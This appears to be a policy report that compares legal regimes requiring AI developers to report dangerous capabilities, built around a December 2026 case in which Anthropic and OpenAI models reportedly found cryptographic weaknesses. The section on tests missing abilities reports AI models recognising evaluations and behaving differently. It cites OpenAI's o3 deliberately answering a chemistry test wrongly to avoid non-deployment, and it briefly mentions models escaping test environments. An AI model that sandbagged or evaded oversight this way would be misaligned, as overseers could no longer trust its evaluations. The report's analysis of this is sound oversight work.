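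## The cryptography findings of December 2026

Two companies warned the US government about a danger before any known attack, while Congress was still debating a legal duty to report. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government "promptly" but did not publish the dates, the affected algorithms or their methods.

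The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so correcting the code would not fix them. The remedy is to switch to *post-quantum cryptography*, a newer set of algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. These algorithms rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

### How the warning became public

The only public dates for the discoveries come from unnamed sources. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report, reports that Anthropic found a flaw in October and OpenAI largely reproduced the result in November. Neither company has confirmed those dates or that the findings concern elliptic curve encryption.

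On November 30 Anthropic published different research, describing a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum algorithms. It had first shown the results to outside cryptographers and the US government (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). When the NSA issued a warning two days later, the timing left readers unsure whether it concerned the published research or something else.

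In a notice on December 2, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography. According to the text quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting systems in use, and that these discoveries and quantum computing together posed "a significant threat". The same day, the NSA, the civilian cyber agency CISA and the White House's cyber office jointly announced that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, publicly supported the faster switch.

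The two government messages are compatible. Military information may have to stay secret for decades, and the NSA says adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. A weakness that poses little danger to bank customers this month could still matter a great deal to an intelligence agency. But officials did not clearly explain to the public how the two messages fit together.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery on December 3. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was "new" and "valid", affected algorithms now in use and was unrelated to Anthropic's published research. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse did not say when the agency had learned of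 it, and he referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. The companies confirmed their role two days later.

In their December 5 statement, Anthropic and OpenAI also said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Britain has kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, at least three and a half years later. The companies know what the weaknesses are, so their new schedule may be a better guide to the danger than the reassurances. It is also easier for a rich technology company to move quickly than for a hospital with twenty-year-old equipment.

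### What early notice achieved

Early notice gives defenders time to replace vulnerable algorithms before attackers learn how to exploit them. Replacement can take years. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 to move their most important systems to new algorithms and until 2035 to finish.

Defenders were lucky that the replacement already existed, because the government could tell everyone to switch without revealing the flaw. Many organisations had already started. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get the improvement without doing anything. But no upgrade can protect messages that an adversary has already recorded under the old encryption.

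The head start may also be short. If the reported dates are right, a second laboratory reached much the same result within about two months of the first. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research.

The companies' approach resembles *coordinated disclosure* of software flaws, in which the finder often gives the software's maker a deadline, commonly 90 days, before publishing the details. But a widely used algorithm has no single maker to notify, and the finder cannot secretly brief all the thousands of organisations that have to act. Anthropic and OpenAI have announced no date for publishing their methods.

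They also gave the information to a government whose own codebreakers might want to use it. Soghoian (2026), a privacy and security specialist, argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the US process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws favours secrecy, and that it probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. In this case the NSA did warn the public. If Anthropic made its discovery in October, the warning came no more than about two months later. Outsiders cannot tell whether the agency had already known about the weaknesses, and Soghoian does not claim it had.

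Anthropic publishes some work of this kind. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described new attacks on two algorithms in detail, because the attacks did not affect any system in use.

### What secrecy cost

Rumours spread because details were missing. Some people believed that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a mathematical problem with large implications for encryption. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote on the evening of December 2 that his company had been "briefed on something" and that it was "a big deal". He advised people to assume that the internet's two most common families of public-key encryption were affected.

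Bitcoin, which was already falling, dropped from about $59,300 to $50,900 by the next morning. Torpey (2026) reports in *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* that the sell-off took about $200 billion off the cryptocurrency market in 24 hours. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that security experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still switch quickly.

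The people best placed to correct the rumours mostly stayed quiet. Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details had to promise secrecy and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke. NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, published a short statement late on December 3 that named no algorithms. One cryptographic engineer tried to work out the affected algorithm from the NSA's advice about what to replace. Hostile governments can do the same, so even general advice gives them some information.

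Secrecy also gave an advantage to the small group who knew. They could protect their own systems first, and a dishonest member could have sold bitcoin before the warning. Soghoian worries most that organisations that do not know what is urgent will upgrade too much too quickly and cause outages.

Most of this harm came from the partial public warning, not from the private notice before it. Naming the algorithms would have helped organisations decide what to replace first, but it would also have shown attackers where to look. A clearer joint explanation on December 2 would have been less risky. By December 5 the companies and the government were coordinating their statements. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes an official's assurance at that point that "bank accounts are not being drained".

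There may also have been pressure to slow the research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, December 6, 2026) compared the agency's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime". *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency denies slowing AI and disputes reports that it asked laboratories to pause code-breaking research. In their joint statement, the companies argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which may mean that someone had suggested slowing it.

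### Whether any AI rule required the notice

No AI-specific duty in force in autumn 2026 clearly required either company to tell the US government what it had found. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, instead pointed to the companies' commitments in the White House Accord. Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed this voluntary agreement on September 29 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Duball describes it as a plan focused on independent audits and internal controls (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

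AI reporting rules generally concern a model and the risks it poses, but the urgent information here was a discovery the model had helped make. Once people understand a mathematical weakness, they may be able to exploit it without the model, so restricting access to the model does not remove the danger. A company could also truthfully report that its new model was excellent at mathematics without mentioning the discovery.

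The companies have not published how much compute they used to train the models involved. The table assumes that training each model took more than 10^26 operations, which is likely for new models from these developers, and uses October 20 as an example discovery date.

| Rule | Does it reach an unreleased model? | Must the company report the discovery? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the company plans to release it in the EU | No | None for the discovery |
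| California's SB 53 | Yes, through internal use | Only if it forms part of a catastrophic-risk assessment | About December 31 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Possibly | Possibly, as part of the risk results | Set by the ministry |
| Executive Order 14409 | Yes, if the developer takes part | No | None |
| FRONTIER Act, if it were law and fully working | Yes, through internal use | Probably, if the risk is large enough | About December 31, or sooner through a verifier |

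The EU would have received the earliest but least informative notice. A company planning to sell the model in Europe had to send the European Commission its compute estimate, probably months before the discovery. The report on the model's abilities was not due until release, and the duty to report serious incidents would not have applied because nobody had attacked anything. The Commission could have asked for test results, but it would have needed a reason.

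California's quarterly summaries do cover internal use, but the state's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out cyberattacks that humans direct. A spy or thief who exploited a mathematical weakness would probably direct the attack, so a company could reasonably leave the discovery out of its assessment. Even if the company included it, a summary sent on December 31 would arrive ten weeks after October 20 and four weeks after the NSA's public warning. The summary would also go to a state emergency office with no clear authority to pass it to the NSA.

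New York and Illinois would not have helped, since their summaries begin in 2027 and use much the same definition.

South Korea requires developers to assess risks during development, which makes it harder for them to omit an awkward result. But the model must also meet the ministry's risk criteria, and a Korean regulator might struggle to apply them to an American model that nobody in Korea can use yet. Even a successful submission would have gone to the South Korean government rather than the US government.

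Executive Order 14409 fits the subject best because it focuses on cyber capabilities and gives the NSA a central role. But it is voluntary, and because the NSA's threshold is classified, outsiders cannot tell whether skill at breaking cryptography counts towards it. A developer that takes part gives officials access to the model, but the order does not require it to disclose a discovery its own staff have already made. Anthropic had separately promised officials early access to some future models after the June export controls. That episode gave both companies a strong practical reason to keep officials informed, so their openness is weak evidence of how a more reluctant developer would behave.

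Commerce's abandoned 2024 proposal might have worked faster than California's law. Companies would have filed a notice on October 15, and the department could then have sent questions about red-team results, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. Questions sent in late October could have produced an account of the discovery by late November. This would have depended on timing, because a company with no outstanding questions would not have had to file again until January 15.

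The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk fits these findings better than California's because it includes help with a "cyber weapon" even when a human directs the attack. The company would still have to judge that the weakness could cause harm on the scale the bill requires. Harm on that scale seems plausible for encryption that protects banks and power grids, although a company could cite the lack of an immediate threat. The bill's quarterly summary would be due at about the same time as California's.

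A licensed verifier could have alerted Commerce sooner, because it would have had to report within seven days of concluding that the model's new abilities invalidated an earlier finding. But the verifier would first have to learn of the discovery, and it might decide that the company's safeguards were still adequate because the model was unreleased and few people had access to it. The 72-hour referral would require an imminent catastrophic risk, which is hard to reconcile with what officials said in December, although the bill defines such a risk loosely enough that the point is arguable.

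Even then, Commerce officials would have to decide for themselves whether to share the report with the NSA, tell Britain or advise the public to switch.

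## What the cases share and where they differ

The ten cases differ in how a notice comes about.

| Case | What triggers it | Who decides | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yearly amount of a chemical | The company | Schedule 2 forecasts: 60 days before the year begins | National authority, then the OPCW |
| US encryption exports | Key length and type of product | The company, or BIS on request | 30 days before some exports; yearly or half-yearly reports | BIS and the NSA |
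| US pathogen research (2026 policy) | Expected effect of an experiment | The scientist; the institution certifies | Before funding; 24 hours for a dangerous result | Funding agency |
| Executive Order 14110 | Training compute or size of cluster | The company | Quarterly, as proposed | Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act | Training compute, or designation | The company or the Commission | Two weeks after the company knows | AI Office |
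| California's SB 53 | Compute and revenue, then any risk assessment | The company | Every three months | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, Illinois and South Korea | Compute, plus revenue in the two states and risk criteria in South Korea | The company | Every three months in the states; set by the ministry in South Korea | Financial regulator; emergency agency; science ministry |
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber capability above a classified threshold | Director of the NSA | None | NSA and other agencies |
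| FRONTIER Act | Compute, revenue and spending, then a risk assessment; or a verifier's finding | The company or a licensed verifier | Every three months; 7 days or 72 hours for a verifier | Commerce Department |
| Cryptography findings | No clear legal trigger | The two companies | None | US government |

They also differ in what happens once the notice arrives.

| Case | Secrecy | What the recipient may do | Maximum penalty | Status, early December 2026 |
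|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Need-to-know access at the OPCW | Inspect; ask the state to fix problems | Set by national law | In force |
| US encryption exports | No stated limit on the NSA's use | Demand details; suspend the exception | Loss of the exception, plus export penalties | In force |
| US pathogen research (2026 policy) | Few details of reviews public | Refuse or stop funding | No federal funding for up to five years | Partly in effect |
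| Executive Order 14110 | Confidential by law | Ask further questions | Civil or criminal penalties | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Trade secrets protected | Test the model; order changes or a recall | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Exempt from public records requests | Nothing stated for the summaries | $1 million per violation | In force |
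| New York, Illinois and South Korea | Exempt from records requests in both states | New York: share summaries. South Korea: order corrections | $3 million for repeat violations in the states; 30 million won in South Korea | States start January 2027; South Korean fines deferred |
| Executive Order 14409 | Threshold and framework unpublished | Test the model; help choose early users | None | Voluntary |
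| FRONTIER Act | Need-to-know access; state attorneys general can opt in | Suspend a model in an emergency | $1 million a day per violation; $10 million a day for defying an order | In committee |
| Cryptography findings | Algorithms and methods withheld | Warn network operators | None | Announced December 5, 2026 |

In nine of the ten cases, the organisation that has to report also decides, at least initially, whether a report is required. The exception is Executive Order 14409, under which the director of the NSA decides, but only after a developer has approached the government.

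Notification deadlines rarely start when a danger is discovered. The pathogen policy's 24-hour deadline does, but no AI rule now in force clearly works this way. The EU's two-week deadline starts when a company learns how much compute its model will need, and the American states require summaries on a regular schedule.

The penalties vary widely. The EU can fine a large company hundreds of millions of euros. South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly €18,000. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* explains that a company that breaks the safety rules can be fined only if it ignores an order to correct the problem. The ministry is generally putting off investigations during 2026, except in cases of serious social harm, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for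 a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Carahsoft, a software reseller. New York's maximum fines are the same.

Incident triggers and capability triggers also overlap. In New York and Illinois, a loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the bill's four incident triggers require no harm, and takes "loss of control" to include any model that breaks out of its test environment. This reading is plausible because the bill does not define the phrase. Under that reading, Commerce would hear within 72 hours about an escape that revealed a dangerous hacking ability. The rule would not cover a model that could help make a biological weapon but never tried to escape.

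In early December, only the EU and California had binding AI reporting duties backed by fines. California's may not last if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of laws the bill's pre-emption clause targets. That would make it harder for a state to argue that its existing law survived.

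### Quantities and judgements

A company can weigh its thiodiglycol, look up a key length or add up its training compute without deciding whether the result is dangerous, and it can usually do so before the risky work begins. But the quantity may have little to do with the danger. Weight is a good guide for a listed chemical, while a compute threshold misses efficient models and includes outdated ones.

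Compute is also much easier for a company to check than for a government. In September 2025 the Asia Business Daily reported that no model anywhere yet met South Korea's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 had already passed it. Officials who rely on public information may therefore not know which companies their law covers.

The triggers that follow danger most closely depend on somebody's judgement, whether a scientist's forecast, a verifier's opinion or the NSA's reading of a classified benchmark. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Liu wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the assessments.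 These centres take no money from the developers, but they work under contract to the Defense Department, the NSA's parent, so they would probably be better at finding technical errors than at resisting pressure from the agency. The proposal would still be an improvement and would not require the government to publish the threshold.

California, New York and Illinois use both kinds of trigger. Compute and revenue determine which companies must report, and each company's own risk assessments determine what it reports. This gives officials more than a number, but it has the weaknesses of both triggers, because it misses dangerous models trained with less compute and relies on developers' judgement for the rest.

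### Filing, inspection and restriction

Some notices lead to an inspection, some can lead to a restriction, and some are only kept on file. These differences affect how much reason companies have to report honestly. Inspection makes a false report riskier, but a company has less reason to tell the truth if the government can respond by stopping its work.

Under the chemical weapons system, the OPCW inspects declared plants extensively but cannot close them, so an honest company has little to lose by declaring. The 2026 pathogen policy combines a funding ban with audits that reviewers are not required to carry out. If they carry out few, a scientist who truthfully reports a dangerous project will face a larger and more certain loss than one who calls it harmless.

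California has neither for its internal-use summaries. Filing can still have some value, because a company that has written down a danger will find it hard to claim later that it did not know. But reports that nobody checks tend to become routine, like the encryption reports that BIS dropped in 2021. An agency may also not follow up on a missing report, as NIH did not with EcoHealth's.

The EU has both kinds of power. The FRONTIER Act would give Commerce a stronger power to restrict, with some protection for companies that report frankly. The Commerce Secretary would have to justify a restriction order at a hearing, and the developer would not have to prove that the model was safe. The Secretary would also have to send each order to Congress and lift it once the danger had passed. A developer might reasonably prefer that to the voluntary system of 2026, in which notice came close to licensing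 without such protections. TechTarget questions whether even the 30-day review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary in practice for companies that work with federal agencies or bid for government contracts.

### Tests can miss dangerous abilities

A developer can report only what its tests reveal, and a test can understate what a model can do. In the AI Security Institute's trial, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten runs. At a success rate of 30%, a developer that ran the simulation once would have a 70% chance of seeing no success. With three runs the chance would be 34%, and with ten it would be about 3%. If the success rate were 7%, the low end of the plausible range, even ten runs would miss the ability almost half the time. Under a duty to report any success, whether a developer had to report would therefore depend heavily on how many runs it paid for.

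Attackers who find a promising model may also give it longer runs, better tools and many more attempts than a tester with a release deadline would.

Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025 Needham and colleagues found that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Later that year OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, found that models were less likely to break rules covertly when their written reasoning showed that they thought they were being tested. In one example, OpenAI's o3 deliberately gave some wrong answers on a chemistry test after coming across a document stating that models that did too well on it would not be deployed. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of independent experts, concluded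 that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

A reporting threshold could encourage deliberate underperformance, called *sandbagging*, because a high score has consequences for the model. However, the chemistry example was contrived and doesn't show how often sandbagging happens in ordinary evaluations. A model recognising that it is being tested is also a bigger problem for tests of conduct than for tests of ability, because it can choose to behave well during the test but can't break into a hardened network without the skill to do so.

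A successful attack in a fair test proves that the model has the ability, but a failed attack proves much less, so a report that a model is dangerous deserves more trust than a report that it is not, or than the absence of a report. Testers can make a failure more informative by removing safeguards, training the model on the task and reading its reasoning for signs that it is holding back. Setting the score that triggers a report well below the dangerous level helps when a test is too short to show a model's full ability, but not when the model deliberately fails it.

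Tests uncovered the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview and Astra before their public release. That is encouraging, but nobody can count the abilities that tests have missed and that no one has used yet.

### The incentive not to look

If a duty begins when a company learns something, the company can avoid the duty by not finding out. The 2023 executive order's interim rule had this gap, and so do the three states' internal-use summaries, because they cover only tests or assessments that a company has carried out.

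No public evidence shows that an AI developer has skipped a test to avoid having to report the result. Leading developers have good reasons to test anyway. Customers and insurers ask about safety, and a company whose model caused a disaster would look much worse if it had never checked. Skipping a test also does little to keep a danger hidden once a model is on sale, because others can test it, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. But outsiders cannot test a model that stays inside the company, so the incentive not to test is strongest where the states rely most on the developer's own assessments.

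The simplest remedy is a duty to test. The EU and South Korea have one, but it applies only once a model falls under their rules. A company could also satisfy it with weak tests unless officials check the methods. New York and Illinois come close to requiring tests. Large developers there must follow a safety framework that describes how they review their risk assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The New York State Senate's text requires a detailed description, but the Illinois General Assembly's does not. In either state, a company that promised monthly tests and skipped them would break the law, but a company might be able to comply by promising very few.

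Outside evaluators are a stronger remedy if they stand to lose something by missing problems. The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act would require Commerce to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. The verifier could keep its licence only if it showed that it had already identified the weakness and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make. It would also have to describe any significant limits the developer had placed on its access, so officials would know what it had been unable to examine. A verifier worried about losing its licence might flag everything, and Commerce might hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three organisations could do the work.

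Illinois has a weaker version, because its auditors have no duty to test the model. The act exempts unredacted audit reports that officials hold from public records requests, but the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to obtain them.

Employees could report what a company and its auditor leave out. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the act's confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protections. Whistleblowers are much more useful when a company hides its test results than when it has avoided testing, because then they can report only the decision not to test, which may be legal. The summary of the FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan's office mentions no whistleblower protection.

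### Whether governments can use the reports

A report helps only if someone can understand it, protect it and act on it. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, has very little money for this. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists the governor's proposal to give the office two positions and $618,000 a year to set up channels for incident reports and internal-use summaries. For comparison, the agenda also lists a proposal for three positions and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for pets during evacuations. California's Department of Justice, which enforces SB 53, would get eight positions and $2.2 million in the first year. In March 2026, committee staff recommended leaving all these items open.

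Two people could probably read everything that arrives. If five large developers each sent four summaries a year, each employee would have about five weeks per summary. Judging whether a summary leaves out something important is harder, because it requires specialists in hacking and biology as well as AI. Two people are unlikely to have all that expertise, and the law gives them no access to the model.

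The EU has a much larger team. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that the AI Office has more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units responsible for enforcement together have 71 people. They cannot work only on notices of large models, because the office has well over 100 responsibilities, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

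The European Commission expects to add about 40 enforcement staff during 2027, if the budget allows. Its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists jobs for people who can design and run model evaluations, and for operations staff who sort incoming messages and flag missed deadlines. Operations staff of this kind might have prevented the failure in the EcoHealth case. The terms may put off the best technical candidates. Applicants must be EU citizens and pass a standard EU recruitment test, and the first contract lasts only a year. AI companies recruit the same people with fewer conditions and much higher pay.

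In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements. Its budget is small, though sources disagree on the amount. U.S. House members wrote in a 2026 letter that Congress allocated CAISI $10 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $11 million, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank that considers the budget far too small, gives $15 million. The $11 million figure is probably the best, because Gates and Szakal work for NIST, CAISI's parent agency. That is about a ninth of the $100 million in computing costs that New York's original RAISE Act used to define a single frontier model.

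The administration asked Congress for $28 million for CAISI for 2027, while proposing to cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million. Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act, thinks CAISI probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. These figures exclude the NSA, which has the main role under Executive Order 14409 and whose budget is classified. The NSA has more people who understand hacking than CAISI does, but a biological danger would fall outside its expertise.

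Only staff with a "specific need to know" may access the reports in Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act, while New York restricts access to staff "authorized to know". Neither phrase sets a technical standard for storing the reports, and a state office may have little experience keeping out foreign spies.

Secrecy can also keep a warning from the people who need it. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Ted Budd (2026) published the senator's letter to two White House officials about reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If those reports were accurate, a bank or hospital that is not a trusted partner would have to rely on officials to contact it directly. The Treasury's new clearinghouse can distribute fixes for software flaws, but a hospital might also need to know that a new model can combine old flaws that its staff have been slow to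 fix.
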